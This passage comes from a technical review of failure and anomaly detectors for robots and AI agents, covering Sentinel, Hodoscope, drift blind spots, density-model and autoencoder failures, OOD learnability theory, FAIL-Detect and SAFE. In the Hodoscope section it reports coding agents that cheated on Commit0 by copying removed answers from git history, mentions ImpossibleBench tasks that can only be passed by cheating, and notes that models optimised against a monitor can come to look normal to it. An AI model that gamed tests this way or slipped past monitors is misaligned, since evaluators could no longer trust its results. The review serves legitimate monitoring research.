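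Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful runs. Because the total can only grow, a run that ends below the threshold never crossed it earlier. This should keep false alarms near 5% on similar runs, provided enough runs were used to set the threshold. The team had only ten for its real robot. With that few, about one new normal run in eleven would cross even a threshold set at the highest total.

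A robot can also fail without moving erratically, for instance by putting an object in the wrong place or standing still. To detect these failures, Sentinel sends the camera's video to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The model also receives a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time allowed, and it judges whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is too slow to stop a flailing arm but acceptable for a stalled one. When given only a single image instead of video, it classified every run as a failure.

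The next table gives results for two tasks. In the simulated task, two robots close a box, and the failures are mostly erratic. In the real-world task, a robot pushes a chair, and there are only ten failed and ten successful runs.

| Task | Consistency of plans | Judgment of progress | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hit rate* | | | |
| Closing a box | 99% | 77% | 100% |
| Pushing a chair | 80% | 90% | 100% |
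| *False-alarm rate* | | | |
| Closing a box | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| Pushing a chair | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The pair helped most in simulated tests where robots mainly failed to make progress. The consistency measure alone caught 44% of those failures and the pair caught 93%, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. For the box, however, the consistency measure already missed few failures, and adding the vision-language model lowered overall accuracy from 96% to 91%.

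Agia and colleagues warn that joining detectors in this way can add false alarms, and Agia (2026) repeats the warning in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*. If either detector can raise the alarm, the joint false-alarm rate is at least the higher of the two rates and at most their sum. For the box, that range is 9% to 15%, and the observed 13% is close to the upper limit. Designers risk more false alarms with each detector they add, because its rate adds to that limit.

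Choosing what to measure clearly helped in the box task. Several other detectors measured how much the camera images differed from those in successful runs. When the team changed the size and shape of the box, these detectors flagged every run, including the 41% in which the robots succeeded. The consistency measure also learns from successful runs, but a new box doesn't affect it unless the robots' plans become unstable.

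The designers still had to decide that failures are either erratic or fruitless, and they concede that some failures may be neither. A robot that steadily closes the box while crushing its contents could pass both tests.

### Comparing groups of agents and asking a person

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) leaves the categories open until somebody has looked at the behaviour. Its tool, also called Hodoscope, compares what different groups of AI agents do and directs a reviewer to the differences. The groups may be different models on the same tasks or one model on different tasks.

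1. The tool splits each run into single actions, such as running a command or editing a file. A language model summarises what the agent did and why, leaving out the names of particular projects so that similar actions get similar summaries.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of numbers, and the tool uses these to place the actions on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
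3. For each group g, the tool estimates the density f of its actions at every point p on the map. It then subtracts the average density of the other K − 1 groups:

Δ(p) = f_g(p) − (1 / (K − 1)) · Σ f_other(p)

4. A person reads actions from the regions where Δ is high and decides whether they are misbehaviour.

If one model has a density of 0.09 at some point and two others have 0.01 and 0.03, Δ for the first model is 0.07. The tool can also suggest a reading order. It multiplies a weight based on Δ by an action's distance to the nearest action already on the reading list, so the reviewer doesn't read many similar actions.

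Hodoscope revealed a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that its makers have removed from software libraries. The makers had left the removed code in each project's git history, the record of past changes, and some agents copied the answers from there. On the map, the copying appeared as a cluster of actions by one model, MiniMax-M2.5. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, that model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. The spacing between scores suggests that there were only 16 tasks, so each of these four drops amounts to two tasks and could partly be chance.

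Although the flaw was new to Commit0, agents had already exploited git history on SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, so an engineer who knew of that case could have written a rule for it. A general instruction to look for problems may not be enough, though. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of the SWE-bench actions, it called the action "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after they had described the exploit.

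To estimate how much work the tool saves, they counted how many actions a reviewer reads before reaching the first clear case of misbehaviour. Besides Commit0 and SWE-bench, they used ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks an agent can pass only by cheating.

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
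| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduces the amount a reviewer has to read by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. Comparing groups makes a large difference on ImpossibleBench, where the misbehaviour makes up 1.1% of actions, but almost none on the other two. These figures measure how quickly a reviewer finds one problem that the researchers could already define by a rule, in a group they had already singled out, not how many other problems the reviewer would miss.

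Hodoscope needs a comparison group that behaves differently, but unlike the detectors for robots, it doesn't need one known to be normal. If every model handed airline customers to a human too early, the hand-offs would not stand out, even if many customers were left without their new flight. A misbehaviour that occurs in only one run may not form a visible cluster. Because a person has to read the highlighted actions, the tool is better suited to reviewing finished runs than to deciding whether to stop an agent while it is running.

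### Turning discoveries into indicators

Once a reviewer has found a kind of misbehaviour, an automatic monitor can look for it. Zhong and colleagues spent less than ten minutes picking six examples of cheating from the ImpossibleBench map, then added them to the instructions of language models that judged whole runs. The AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.68 to 0.71 for GPT-4.1. For GPT-5.4-mini, which was already a much better judge, the AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.93, and the hit rate at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have focused the stronger model on particular tricks at the expense of its own broader reasoning. If so, a list of known failures can make a capable monitor worse at noticing others.

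Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, automate more of this process for robots and cars. A vision-language model takes images from before and after each recorded failure and generates an explanation of what went wrong. A language model then sorts the explanations into categories. It repeats the sorting with differently worded instructions and merges the results into one list, because the results of a single attempt depend too much on the wording. Failures that fit no category are set aside for later study.

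The finished list goes into the instructions of a monitor that watches new video and predicts failures. For a robot that navigates offices, the list includes thin protruding objects, featureless walls and narrow gaps. In one demonstration, the robot's controller treated a glass door as open space. The monitor matched the scene to a known type of failure and switched to a safer controller, which avoided the collision.

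The table gives F1 scores in percent for dashcam videos of human drivers and for the office robot. The trained classifiers learned from labelled examples of failure. "New" means videos from another collection or a different building.

| Monitor | Driving | Driving, new | Office | Office, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 65 | 25 | 79 | 22 |
| Language model without the list | 54 | 70 | 67 | 41 |
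| Language model with the list | 71 | 78 | 77 | 50 |

The list improved the language model's score in all four tests, including the two in new surroundings, where the trained classifiers did badly. Examples, by contrast, made GPT-5.4-mini perform worse. A monitor may recognise more variations when given descriptions of general categories than when given six specific actions, but the tasks and models differ too much to be sure.

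The categories can also guide repairs. Gupta and colleagues gave the office robot 40,000 extra training samples from places that matched its known weaknesses, and its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples collected evenly across the environment reduced it only to 34%.

No person has to label the categories, but the explanations behind them can be wrong. When a language model compared the explanations with experts' explanations of the same robot manipulation failures, they agreed in 76% of simulated cases and 57% of real ones. The categories were more reliable than the individual explanations, and the merged list covered all eight of the experts' failure types.

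The method also starts from recordings that someone has already identified as failures. A failure is easy to identify when a robot hits a wall. But the records would show the airline agent's polite hand-off as a finished conversation, and no one would identify it as a failure until someone checked the booking.

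## Which failures look normal

A detector trained on normal operation has blind spots, which are classes of failures or perturbations that it scores as normal and so can't flag. Every monitor has blind spots, but whoever writes a list of indicators knows roughly what it leaves out. Nobody chose the blind spots of a learned detector, and normal data alone may not reveal them. Gradual change is an obvious one to check for, since a sensor that goes wrong slowly may never give a reading that differs much from the one before it.

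### Slow drift in four simulated robots

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, looked for such a blind spot in four simulated robots: the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the four-legged Ant and the one-legged Hopper. A monitor uses a learned dynamics model to predict the robot's next sensor readings, and its score is the squared prediction error.

Each episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. After 300 undisturbed steps, Hong added an offset to the velocity readings. With n for the number of steps since the start of the disturbance, the offset took one of two forms:

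linear drift = ε · n

sinusoidal drift = ε · sin(2π · 0.01 · n)

The sine completes a cycle every 100 steps. The intensity ε took 16 values between 0.0001 and 0.5, with 80 episodes for each combination of settings. Three families of detector watched the prediction error:

- The doubt index smooths the error and raises an alarm when it stays more than z standard deviations above its undisturbed level for W steps in a row.
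- The variance detector compares how much the error fluctuates within 50 steps with its normal fluctuation.
- The percentile detector compares unsmoothed errors over five steps with the 95th or 99th percentile of undisturbed errors.

Under linear drift, the share of episodes with an alarm jumped from almost none to almost all within a narrow range of intensities. The table gives the intensity at which this happened for different settings of the doubt index. The last column is that intensity times 700, the number of steps from the start of the drift to the end of a full episode.

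| Robot | Normal prediction error | Intensity at the jump | Offset by the end of a full episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.21–2.8 |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.21–2.1 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.07–0.7 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 | 4.9–8.4, if it stayed upright |

An operator could not have worked out these thresholds from normal data. Hopper has the most predictable movements but the highest threshold. The formula ε* ∝ z^α · W^β fits well when applied separately to HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, but doubling z raises the threshold by about 35% on HalfCheetah and about 155% on Ant, and a single formula for all four robots fits poorly. To find out how much drift a monitor will miss, the operator has to add drift to the robot it watches, which means choosing a kind of failure to test.

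On HalfCheetah, a larger dynamics model cut the normal error from 0.254 to 0.145 but left the threshold about where it was. Hong attributes this to the detector measuring errors relative to their normal spread, which also shrinks. This explanation holds only if the extra error caused by the drift shrinks in proportion, and it isn't obvious why it should. The improvement may instead have been too small to shift the threshold noticeably. If the extra error grows with the square of ε, the threshold should have fallen by only about a quarter.

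The classical way to detect slow drift is to add up small deviations until the total passes a limit. Hong tried CUSUM, the best-known method of this kind, and found a false-alarm rate above 95% even when there was no drift, because the prediction error wanders during normal operation.

### Why the sine went unnoticed

Hong reports that no detector caught sinusoidal drift on any robot, even at an intensity of 0.5, and concludes that no monitor based on prediction error can detect periodic drift. Hong suggests that the upward and downward deviations cancel over each cycle. In one comparison on HalfCheetah, with ε at 0.01, the power of the error signal was about 200 times its normal level under linear drift and 0.8 times its normal level under sinusoidal drift.

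This comparison is very uneven because a linear drift's offset reaches 700 times the intensity setting by the end of an episode, while a sine's never exceeds the setting. The smallest linear drift in the table reached 0.07 by the end, so any sine with an intensity below 0.07 was smaller than every drift that the doubt index is known to have caught. Its failure to detect those sines doesn't show whether it can detect cycles. Only the highest sine settings are informative. A sine at 0.5 peaks at about the offset that a linear drift of 0.0007 reaches by the end, and the more sensitive detectors caught linear drifts of that size on every robot except Hopper.

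Cancellation can't explain the silence at 0.5 either, because the monitor squares its errors. If r is the normal error and u the extra error caused by the drift, then:

‖r + u‖² = ‖r‖² + 2 r · u + ‖u‖²

The last term can't average out over a cycle, as the middle term may, because extra errors of 0.3 and −0.3 each add 0.09 to it. Cancellation would keep the monitor from detecting a sine only if the monitor added up errors with their signs.

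A slow offset may escape for a different reason, which is that it shifts both the model's input and the reading used to check the prediction. Suppose a robot moves at a steady 2.0 metres per second and its sensor reads 0.3 too high. The model receives 2.3 and predicts that the speed will stay the same. The next reading is also 2.3, so the prediction error is zero although the robot is slower than its controller assumes. More generally, let b be the offset and let k be the share of it that the model passes on to its prediction. The extra error is then:

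u = k · bₜ − bₜ₊₁ = −(1 − k) · bₜ − (bₜ₊₁ − bₜ)

If k is 1, only the change from one step to the next remains. For the sine at 0.5, that change is at most 0.031. It adds less than 0.001 to the squared error, which is negligible compared with HalfCheetah's normal error of 0.163.

But k can't be exactly 1 in these experiments, because some detectors caught a linear drift with ε at 0.0003, which changes by only 0.0003 per step. Either the model passed on large offsets imperfectly, or the false readings made the robot move in ways that the model predicted badly. Either effect should also have left some trace of a sine at 0.5, so the shared offset probably explains much of the detectors' failure to respond, but perhaps not all of it. A better experiment would give the linear and sinusoidal drifts the same peak, then add a faster sine and a constant offset. If detectors caught the fast sine and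 missed the constant offset, the cause would be slowness, with periodicity mattering little.

The Walker2d results are another reason for caution. The detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of episodes with almost no drift, so it is hard to see how they raised almost none under the sine drift unless Hong first subtracted the false alarms. Hong also doesn't report whether the sine drift made the robots perform worse. If it didn't, the detectors were right not to raise an alarm. The study is a single-author preprint, and Hong promises the code only on publication. It is good evidence that slow drift can go unnoticed, but not that periodic drift always will.

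### A fall before the alarm

At an intensity of 0.05, Hopper fell before any detector fired, on average 25 steps after the drift began, when the offset had reached about 1.25. Hong attributes this to the detectors needing about 50 steps of data after the onset. That is plausible for the variance detector, but the percentile detector uses only five steps, so it would have had time to fire if the errors had been large enough.

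The result also fits poorly with the idea of a single threshold, because 0.05 is at least four times the intensity at which the doubt index begins to detect drift on Hopper. According to Hong, detection succeeds just above the threshold, fails at moderate intensities because the robot falls too soon, and succeeds again when the drift is so large that a few steps are enough to detect it. Hopper is unsteady and fell in about half of the episodes even with almost no drift, but stronger drift raised that to more than 99% at nearly every other intensity.

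### Density models and unfamiliar images

The robots' monitor had a simple dynamics model. A more powerful model of normal data might have fewer blind spots, and density models are a natural test of this because they are meant to estimate how probable each case is. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a neural density model called Glow on one collection of images and tested it on another. They measured the result in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each brightness or colour value. Fewer bits mean that the model assigns the image a higher probability.

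| Training images | New images from the same collection | Images from a different collection |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |

In both cases, the model gave the unfamiliar images a higher density than the familiar ones. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a difference of 1.07 bits per value is about 3,300 bits per image. A monitor that flagged low densities would have raised more alarms on dogs and trucks than on house numbers, even though the model was trained without any house numbers. Two other kinds of density model behaved the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give photographs a higher density.

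Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect partly to how much the images vary. Suppose that normal measurements and failures both have a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for normal measurements and 0.1 for failures. Nearly all the failures then lie close to the peak of the normal density, so they look more normal than the normal cases do. With thousands of measurements, this difference in density becomes enormous. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports a related pattern, in which simple images receive the highest densities and complex ones the lowest. Correcting the score for complexity made the same models about as good at detection as the best methods then available.

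This problem could also matter outside image collections. A frozen robot or an agent that repeats one short message produces very simple data, and a density model might give that data an excellent score.

### Typical cases and probable ones

One reply is that the models were fine but the monitoring methods used them wrongly. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet nobody would expect to see 100 heads, because only one sequence has 100 heads and vastly more have about 60. The sequences with about 60 heads are the ones that turn up in practice, and they are called typical.

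Similarly, if an image consisted of 3,072 independent values with a standard deviation of 1, the density would be highest at the average image, but nearly all images would lie about 55 units away from it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed raising an alarm when the density is unusual in either direction:

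score = | average of −ln p(x) over a batch − H |

Here H is the average of −ln p(x) over the training data. For the coin, H is 67.3, and −ln p(x) for a sequence of 100 heads is 51.1. The difference of 16.2 is about eight standard deviations, so the test would flag the sequence. To set the threshold, the monitor draws many batches of the same size from normal data that the model did not train on and takes the 99th percentile of their scores.

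The next table gives the share of batches that the test flagged. All rows use Glow except the last, which uses PixelCNN, another density model. The false-alarm rate was between 1% and 5%.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | House numbers | 78% | 100% | 100% |
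| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Clothing | Letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The test fixes the worst cases, but often only when several unfamiliar images arrive together, so it is of little use against a failure that happens once. In other cases it fails whatever the batch size. For example, a model trained on faces assigned photographs of animals and vehicles almost exactly the same range of densities as new faces. The same problem arises with the coin. A sequence of 60 heads followed by 40 tails is plainly suspicious, but its value is exactly 67.3, so it gets a perfect score.

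### Perfect densities in different coordinates

Better density models would not remove the problem, according to Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Their argument starts from the fact that the same case can be described in many equivalent ways, just as a point on a map can have different coordinates. If an invertible function f converts one description into another, nothing is lost, and a failure remains a failure. But the density changes. For a single measurement, the rule is:

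density of f(x) = density of x / |slope of f at x|

The density falls where f spreads cases out and rises where f squeezes them together. For example, suppose x follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and we describe each case by u, the share of cases below it. The slope of u as a function of x is the density of x, so the density of u is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1.

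| x | Density of x | u | Density of u | Density of x relative to a background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.50000 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.97725 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 0.99997 | 1 | 0.0024 |

A case at 4 has about 1/3,000 the density of a case at 0 in the first description and the same density in the second, so a density monitor that uses u can't rank any case above another. The typicality test can't separate them either, because −ln 1 is 0 for every case and H is also 0. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable description can produce any ranking. They also show that, with two or more measurements, one can swap the densities of a normal case and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution.

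Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely choose coordinates to defeat a detector, but other factors still shape the coordinates. A camera's settings and image compression affect pixel values, and a network's activations take whatever form helped with the task it trained on. A low density is evidence of failure only if the coordinates happen to spread failures out, and an engineer who uses a density model assumes that they do.

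The last column of the table makes an assumption of this kind explicit. It divides the density of x by the density of a background distribution that stands for anomalies, here one three times as spread out. Changing the description divides both densities by the same slope, so the ratio stays the same. However, someone has to choose the background, which amounts to guessing how anomalies are distributed. This guess is less specific than a list of failures, but it can't come from normal data.

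### Autoencoders that rebuild anomalies

Reconstruction methods have a similar weakness. The very simple autoencoder in the earlier example rebuilt the point (10, 10) perfectly because it lies on the line that the normal data follow. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, give the general proof for linear autoencoders. Let the columns of V be the main directions in which normal data vary, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The autoencoder turns a case x into x V Vᵀ. For any case of the form a = c Vᵀ, the reconstruction is:

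a V Vᵀ = c (Vᵀ V) Vᵀ = c Vᵀ = a

The error is zero because VᵀV is the identity matrix, and this holds however large c is. A case can therefore be arbitrarily far from the normal data and still get the best possible score.

Most practical autoencoders are nonlinear, but many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Beyond the edge of the normal data, these units may stop switching on or off, and from there on the network behaves like a linear one. In small two-dimensional tests, Bouman and Heskes found regions well outside the normal data where the network reconstructed points better than it did many normal cases. Smoother sigmoid units reduced this problem, but the network could still reconstruct points too well in a region between two clusters of normal data.

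They then trained an autoencoder to compress images of handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s into two numbers each and reconstruct them. By searching through decoded pairs of numbers, they found an image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014. The lowest error for any training image was 8.47, about 600 times as high. Another autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while its error for real digits was at least 1.61.

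These images came from a deliberate search, so they prove that blind spots exist but not that natural failures often land in them. The problem appeared in only some cases, depending on the digits and the random starting weights, and a problem region sometimes vanished after one round of training and came back after the next. One suspicious region contained slanted 1s, which an operator would want the detector to accept. An autoencoder can still pass every test on normal data and have a large blind spot. Bouman and Heskes recommend running the same kind of search before relying on an autoencoder, which is sensible because the search needs no examples of failure.

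### When normal data are enough

All these blind spots belong to particular methods, so a better method might avoid them. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether some algorithm could learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar data from normal examples alone. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they proved that no algorithm can do so without assumptions about the data. Learning here means that, as the number of normal examples grows, the detector's error rate approaches the lowest rate that any detector in its class could achieve, for every combination of normal and unfamiliar data under consideration.

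Suppose half of all runs fail in each of two factories, and a certain measurement is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in normal runs. In failed runs, it is spread evenly between 2 and 3 in factory A and between 0.5 and 1 in factory B. In A, the best rule flags everything above 1 and makes no errors. In B, that rule would miss every failure and misclassify 50% of runs, so it is better to flag everything above 0.5 and misclassify 25%. But a detector that learns from normal runs receives the same data in both factories, so it has to return the same rule. If it flags everything above 0.75, its error rate is 12.5 percentage points higher than necessary in each factory. No rule can keep the excess below 12.5 points in both, however many normal runs the detector learns from.

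Failures overlap with normal runs in factory B, but learning to detect failures can be impossible even without overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, even for an algorithm that can collect unlimited normal data. If normal runs so far have measured 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, a new run at 0.7 could be a new kind of normal run or a kind of failure that occurs only at that value. However many examples the detector has, some combinations of normal and failed runs will fit them equally well but differ on which values in between are failures.

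Their results also list assumptions that make learning possible. In each row below, normal cases and failures don't overlap.

| Further assumption | Can a detector learn from normal data? | Can designers know in advance how much data they need? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | – |
| Every failure lies more than a distance τ from all normal cases | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
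| The density of normal cases, or of failures, changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
| The normal region has no gaps or dents | No, with two or more measurements | – |
| The same, and normal cases have a density within it | Yes | No |

If every failure is more than τ away from normal cases, as in the second row, the monitor can use a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1, which accepts anything within τ of a normal example and flags the rest. With τ = 0.15 and the three examples above, it accepts 0.6 and flags 0.7. Under this condition, the detector never misses a failure, and its false alarms become rarer as new normal examples fill the gaps.

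Filling the gaps can take an impractical amount of data. If ten examples are enough to cover the range of one measurement, covering every combination of ten measurements takes about ten billion examples. Real data usually occupy a small part of that space, which is presumably one reason detectors do much better in practice than the worst case suggests. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that real data and the standard tests have properties like this that make detection easier. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from normal ones in both subject and style, but they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

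Normal-only training is still an option under these theorems, but it can't be guaranteed to catch all unanticipated failures, so a designer has to assume a gap of τ instead. Nobody can check that assumption against failures that haven't happened yet. The airline agent's early hand-off, with activations close to those of successful runs, is the sort of case that breaks it. The gap may also close over time, because models optimised against a monitor can come to look normal to it.

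### Better representations and narrower assumptions

If failures lie too close to normal cases, a designer can try to describe the cases differently to move failures farther away. Activations are attractive because a trained network has already learned to separate many things that look alike in raw data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that a classifier learns only the distinctions its task requires. They trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to distinguish dogs from cats in training, and the activations for the two largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

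To estimate how much information the activations contain, they also trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both normal and unfamiliar images. Even with these labels, which a monitor trained only on normal data lacks, the classifier could not completely separate the two on the harder collections. They treat the remaining error as a limit for every detector that reads those activations, but it is only an estimate, because a more flexible classifier might have found differences that a linear one can't.

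Even when the activations contain the right information, a detector may fail to pick it out. Li and colleagues reduced the activations to the combinations most useful for recognising a given collection of unfamiliar images. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For one network, however, the combinations that worked best for one collection made detection worse on two others. Yahiaoui and colleagues similarly found that the best choice of layer depended on the kind of novelty. Li and colleagues judged that larger models and more training data did not resolve the problem either. Their tests concern image classifiers, and a network trained on a broader task may well preserve more distinctions. But it is still hard to know beforehand which of those distinctions a future failure will affect.

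The remaining reply is to give up on detecting every failure and assume something about the ones that matter. The assumption can be as weak as a minimum distance from normal cases or as strong as a specific fault. A fairly strong assumption makes slow drift in a velocity sensor easy to detect. Suppose a joint turns at 2.0 radians per second while the sensor reports 2.3. An engineer who expects such an offset can compare the reported speed with the change in the joint's angle. Over a tenth of a second, the angle changes by 0.20 radians, but the reported speed implies 0.23. This check works whether the offset is constant, linear or sinusoidal, as long as the difference stands out from the noise.

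A learned dynamics model may receive the same angles and speeds, so the offset should affect its prediction error too. But in a step of a hundredth of a second, an offset of 0.3 changes the predicted angle by only 0.003, which adds 0.000009 to the squared error. The engineer's check works because it tests only whether the angles and speeds agree. It would therefore miss a motor that is slowly losing strength, because the angles and speeds would still agree.

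## Whether detectors built from known failures recognise new ones

An engineer who compares a joint's reported speed with the change in its angle is anticipating a particular fault. Someone who trains a detector on recorded failures assumes more broadly that the next failure will resemble those. Someone who trains it only on normal operation assumes that the next failure will differ greatly from normal operation.

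A probe trained on known failures and a detector that measures distance from normal operation can give different results for the same run. Suppose a system has two activations, normal runs lie near (0, 0), and every recorded failure lies near (3, 0). A probe trained to separate the two groups will use only the first activation, because the second doesn't help. It would score a new kind of failure at (0, 4) like a normal run, while the distance detector would score it higher than any recorded failure. But a harmless new task could also lie at (0, 4), and then the probe would correctly score it as normal while the distance detector would raise a false alarm.

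Which detector does better therefore depends on what future cases look like, and only experiments can settle that. A fair experiment gives both detectors the same internal features, since otherwise one may win because it has better inputs. It also tests them on a kind of failure that is missing from the failure-trained detector's examples. This condition is easy to overlook because a test can be new in many other ways. Suppose a detector has learned from conversations in which the airline agent handed off flight changes too early. Handing off a refund request too early involves a new task, and handing off too early after the customer writes the date in an odd format involves a new perturbation, but both are the same kind of failure. Announcing a refund that the agent never paid would be a new kind.

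### A robot monitor trained on successes

Robots that learn by imitating people are trained on successful demonstrations, which also provide data on normal operation. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, used such data to build a monitor called FAIL-Detect. They argue that collecting a full set of failures is often infeasible. Even in the simple task of putting a square nut on a peg, one robot sometimes failed to pick up the nut, dropped it early in some runs and late in others, and sometimes left it tilted on the peg in one of several ways.

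The monitor reads features of the camera images, which come from a network trained together with the robot's controller, and the state of the robot itself. Xu and colleagues compared several ways to turn these observations into an anomaly score. The most consistent was a new one called logpZO:

1. Training takes an observation O from a successful run and some random noise Z, and mixes them in a proportion s between 0 and 1: O[s] = O + s · (Z − O).
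2. A network f learns to predict the direction from the observation to the noise: f(O[s], s) ≈ Z − O.
3. In use, the monitor adds the prediction for s = 0 to the new observation: Ẑ = O + f(O, 0).
4. The anomaly score is the squared length of the result, ‖Ẑ‖².

The network is meant to move familiar observations close to zero, where the noise lies, and leave unfamiliar ones farther out, so Xu and colleagues describe the score as a density estimate. With a single step, though, the score may be closer to a reconstruction error. At s = 0 the mixture contains no noise. If training draws the noise independently of the observation, the network's best guess for Z is Z's average, which is zero, so its best prediction is −O. A perfect network would then give every familiar observation a score of 0, and the score would measure how badly the network reproduces its input. That would give the method the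 same weakness as autoencoders, which sometimes reproduce strange inputs very well.

The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a limit that changes during the run. Xu and colleagues set this limit using further successful runs. They tested the monitor on four simulated tasks, both in normal conditions and with the camera moved up by 10 centimetres partway through. They also had a real two-armed robot fold a towel and clean up a spill. In some of these runs, a person pulled at the towel, the towel started crumpled next to an unfamiliar spatula, or the robot had to wipe with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones.

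FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy, the average of its hit rate and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Guessing would give 50%. A monitor that caught 60% of failures and raised false alarms on 8% of successful runs would score 76%. FAIL-Detect trains without failures, so every failure in these tests was new to it. The figures therefore estimate how well it detects unanticipated failures of the sorts that these tasks produce.

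These estimates are somewhat optimistic because they take the best result in each test from all the scores the team tried, then average those results. An operator without recorded failures can't tell which score will be best. In simulation, logpZO did best in more than half of the 16 accuracy comparisons, and the consistency measure from the robot monitor Sentinel did best in four. logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 for Sentinel's measure.

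The evidence from the real robot is more limited. In the ordinary towel task, the robot failed only twice in 50 runs, and the team deliberately put both failures in the 20 test runs, so the hit rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. When the team set the limits in normal conditions and then altered the scene, most of the scores flagged too many successful runs, and some flagged nearly all of them. Resetting the limits with successful runs from the altered scene helped, but an operator would have to collect those runs first. Xu and colleagues point out that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky, so some people might want an alarm for them.

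Xu and colleagues also noticed that the scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether its gripper was open, than on the images. This would presumably help detect a dropped nut more than a tilted one. The study doesn't show whether a detector trained on failures would have done better, because they assumed that no failures were available and so left such detectors out.

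### Failure labels and unfamiliar tasks

*SAFE* (2025) presents the opposite case. It concerns vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. People often give these robots new tasks, and a monitor that treats everything unfamiliar as a failure would raise an alarm on many of them. *SAFE* therefore trains one detector on successes and failures from several tasks and tests it on tasks not in the training data.

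The detector reads the activations e from the robot model's last layer. In its simpler version, a small feedforward network g turns the activations at each step into a number, and the detector applies the logistic function σ to it and adds up the results so far:

s(t) = Σ σ(g(e))

Training pushes these totals up in failed runs and down in successful ones. For example, a run whose four steps score 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 has a total of 1.9, while a run with four steps at 0.1 has a total of 0.4. Each run needs only one label, so nobody has to mark when things went wrong. Another version uses a recurrent network, which processes the steps in order and can take earlier ones into account.

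The tests covered three robot models, OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀-FAST. The main simulated benchmark has ten tasks, with 50 runs of each, and the experimenters kept three tasks out of training. A smaller benchmark has four tasks for each of two robots, and they kept out one task per robot. The real robot had 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures of each, and they kept out three. The table gives AUROCs, and the first two columns of results are averages over the simulated benchmarks.

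| Detector | Learns from failed runs | Simulation, known tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, known tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network (SAFE-MLP) | Yes | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.868 | 0.642 |
| Recurrent network (SAFE-LSTM) | Yes | 0.823 | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.587 |
| Nearest neighbours, by angle | Yes | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.802 | 0.595 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Yes | 0.803 | 0.675 | 0.755 | 0.539 |
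| logpZO | Yes | 0.797 | 0.710 | 0.644 | 0.522 |
| Variation among sampled movements | No | 0.713 | 0.708 | – | – |

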